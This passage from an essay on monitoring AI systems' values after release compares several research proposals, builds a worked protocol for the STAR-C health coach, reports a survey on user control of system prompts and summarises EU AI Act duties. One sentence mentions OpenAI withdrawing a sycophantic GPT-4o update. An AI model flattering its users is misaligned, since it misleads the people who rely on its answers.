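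The second requirement is especially useful when a system changes often. If the record links privacy to the memory feature, a developer who alters that feature knows which findings to recheck. For the last requirement, Herrmann and colleagues borrow a model from the 1990s, in which a system starts from a jointly designed "seed", grows through use and is thoroughly reorganised from time to time.

Tzeng and Dignum call for long-term monitoring and auditing. They also point out that people can act against a value for a while without abandoning it. Someone who cares about the environment might drive to work in a storm and make up for it by skipping a weekend car trip. Monitoring that flagged every such lapse would be useless, but they acknowledge it is unclear when a temporary deviation has become permanent.

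Nakao, who was injured while using a running app, would let users change the app's policy on what information it presents. They could do this through a function in the app or by working together, as people do on Wikipedia and open-source software.

| Proposal | Main task after release | Who does it | What its proponents have tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrello and van de Poel | Watch for unintended effects and redesign | Designers | An illustration using an existing app |
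| Glass Box, as used by Verdiesen and Dignum | Check behaviour against requirements, then review | An oversight body | Elicitation with 12 experts |
| Herrmann and colleagues | Revise recorded values and compromises | Stakeholders and designers | Nothing yet |
| Tzeng and Dignum | Audit alignment over long periods | Left open | Nothing yet |
| Nakao | Revise what the app tells its users | User groups | Nothing yet |

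None of these papers reports a test in a running system. OpenAI's withdrawal of its sycophantic GPT-4o update shows that a company can reverse a change within days, but it did not test any of these procedures. So there is no evidence yet that the procedures would detect a mismatch earlier than ordinary complaints do, or lead to better decisions about it.

### A protocol for a health coach

Working through one value shows what such a procedure would involve. In *Responsible design of an AI system for health behavior change*, Lindgren, Lindvall and Richter-Sundberg (2025) describe the development of STAR-C, a digital coach for preventing cardiovascular disease in a Swedish region. They worked with health professionals, researchers and six prospective users, and linked each value to a social norm and then to a goal for the coach. Autonomy, for example, led to the norm that people decide about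 their own behaviour, so the coach should help them set goals that suit their readiness to change.

STAR-C was still a prototype in this work. The protocol below is an invented continuation that starts from the same value.

| Step | Rule for the coach |
|---|---|
| Value | Autonomy: the user decides which habit to change and how fast |
| Measurable sign | The share of users who would not choose their current goal again |
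| Threshold | 15 per cent or more in two consecutive months |
| Who is asked again | Users who gave either answer, people who have stopped using the coach, household members and nurses |
| What may change | How often the coach suggests goals, how ambitious they are and whether the user must confirm them |
| What stays fixed | Medical safety limits and the user's right to refuse a goal |

Each month, the team asks 200 randomly chosen users whether they would choose their current goal again if they were starting today. In a trial before release, 10 per cent said no.

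Counting completed goals would be easier but could be misleading. One STAR-C participant said that his main reward was seeing his accomplishments over time, and he skipped planned exercise when his tracking device had no charge. Someone like him might have a log full of completed goals even if he cared more about the record than the goals.

The threshold has to allow for chance. If the true share stays at 10 per cent, a sample of 200 will reach 15 per cent about one month in sixty. A team that reacted every time would have nearly a one in five chance of a false alarm each year. Waiting for two such months in a row reduces this to well under 1 per cent. If the true share rises to 20 per cent, the sample will reach the threshold in both of the next two months about 94 per cent of the time. The extra month's delay is acceptable for goal-setting but not for chest pain, so the team should investigate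 every report of harm immediately.

An overall figure can also hide a group that the coach serves badly. Suppose 30 of the 200 users have chronic pain. If 12 of them and 8 of the other 170 would not choose their goal again, the total is still 10 per cent, but the figure for users with chronic pain is 40 per cent. One STAR-C participant had pain that kept her from exercising, and another complained that commercial apps don't count slow walking as walking. The team should therefore invite extra people from such groups and report their answers separately.

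When the figure crosses the threshold, the team first checks whether it has updated the coach and whether different kinds of people have started using it. It then shows participants the history of their own goals and asks what went wrong. The right response depends on the cause:

- If an update has let the coach raise targets without asking, the team restores the confirmation step.
- If many new users have joined through their employers and feel pushed, the team has to find out what autonomy means to them.
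- If users now want to choose only the overall aim and leave the daily targets to the coach, the team may revise the norm and the question. It should ask the old and new questions side by side for a few months, so that it can still compare the results with earlier ones.

The last kind of change may never trigger the alarm, because people who have grown used to letting the coach decide may well say they would choose the same goal again. The team therefore also needs to interview a few users every year, whatever the monthly figure, and ask what they would want to decide for themselves.

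### Limits that hold for every user

The coach can adapt its tone, its reminders and the habits it works on to each user. But if someone reports chest pain, it shouldn't raise their exercise target, even if they have asked it to push them hard. Under Umbrello and van de Poel's distinction between promoting and respecting values, personalisation can vary how a system promotes what a user cares about, while the values it must respect limit what it may do for any user.

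Most users seem to want some control over system prompts, but not full control. Of the 109 people surveyed for *Who Controls the Conversation?*, 79 per cent wanted some influence over the prompts, but only 8 per cent wanted to edit them without restriction. More people preferred to set preferences (20 per cent), choose from ready-made options (15 per cent) or let the prompt adapt automatically (14 per cent). Some doubted their own ability to write a good prompt, and others worried that people would use full control to obtain dangerous information. The researchers add that users could disable important safeguards, and that companies might use customisation to shift responsibility onto users.

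Among users, 89 per cent also wanted at least some transparency about the instructions, although 73 per cent accepted that publishing system prompts carries security risks. Asked when they wanted this information, 60 per cent chose the first time they use a system and 55 per cent chose system updates. Updates can be frequent. In July 2025, xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok on three dates within a week. One of the instructions it changed was about whether answers could be politically incorrect.

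The researchers recommend keeping every version of a system prompt and recording who made each change and why. If a change substantially alters the system's behaviour, the company should assess which groups it affects most. For the health coach, these records would show whether a new instruction preceded a rise in unwanted goals.

The survey covered only English speakers who already use AI, and it recorded what they say they want. Many of them might still ignore a notice about an update. It left out people who are affected only by other people's use of AI, though they have the most to gain from fixed limits because they can't change the settings themselves.

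### Who decides

In the STAR-C project, experts and prospective users disagreed about whether the coach should address body weight. The experts left it out because they feared it would cause shame, and preferred to focus on behaviour that is easier to change. But the users named losing weight as a main reason for changing how they eat and exercise. Offering weight goals only to people who ask for them would respect their choice, but someone with an eating disorder might be especially keen to switch the option on. A vote among six users or nine experts wouldn't settle whether to offer it. The team needs evidence about who is harmed, and someone with the authority to act on it.

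Tzeng and Dignum list the groups whose values might count: direct users, those who deploy the system, affected people, the majority of society, vulnerable groups and policymakers. They leave open how to weigh these groups against each other.

As Nakao's comparison with Wikipedia shows, the people who edit a shared policy are those who choose to take part. Suppose a running app has 10,000 users, and 300 of them vote on whether to reward longer runs. If 240 are in favour, the proposal passes with 80 per cent of the vote, although only 2.4 per cent of users voted for it. Keen runners are more likely to vote than people who gave up after an injury, and partners who look after the children during the longer runs have no vote.

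Including indirect stakeholders in the vote isn't enough if users greatly outnumber them. In VSD's value dams and flows technique, designers avoid features that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose and favour those that many support. Herrmann and colleagues criticise it for adding up responses without considering differences in power. Suppose a feature lets the health coach send reminders to a user's partner, and the team will drop any feature that at least 10 per cent strongly oppose. It asks 900 users, none of whom strongly object, and 100 partners, of whom 60 do. Only 6 per cent of the whole group strongly object, so the team keeps the feature. If it counted the partners separately, it would find that 60 per cent of them strongly object and drop the feature.

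Separate counts for each affected group protect indirect stakeholders better than a single total. They don't show which of two groups should prevail when both have good reasons, but the team at least has to explain why it overruled one of them.

The provider's interests matter too. STAR-C's experts chose not to involve a company in the design so that they could focus on non-commercial values. One prospective user would accept a coach that pushed for change if the health service provided it, but not if a company did. A company that earns money from frequent use has a reason to dismiss an alarm about autonomy. Publishing the threshold before release and letting an outside body see the monthly figures would make the alarm harder to dismiss.

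### What EU law requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires monitoring of systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that assesses people's creditworthiness. The provider (usually the developer) must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that it still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

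Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market, and again after any "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects either the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in advance. Personalisation that works as documented would therefore not normally require a new assessment, however different two users' copies become.

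These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys. An AI coach for general fitness would probably not count as high-risk, but one sold as a medical device might.

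The EU AI Act covers people's values only indirectly. It protects health, safety and fundamental rights, which overlap with values such as privacy and fairness. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, also bans some manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban would rarely cover an AI coach that gradually led someone to care more about badges than health.

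The monitoring rules do not require a provider to ask people what they value or whether their priorities have changed. The closest duty is in Article 27, which applies to public bodies and to banks that use AI for credit scoring, among others. Before first using a high-risk system, they must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights, and they must update the assessment if the relevant facts change. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of the affected groups, but this is optional, so a bank could meet these duties without asking loan applicants what they consider fair.
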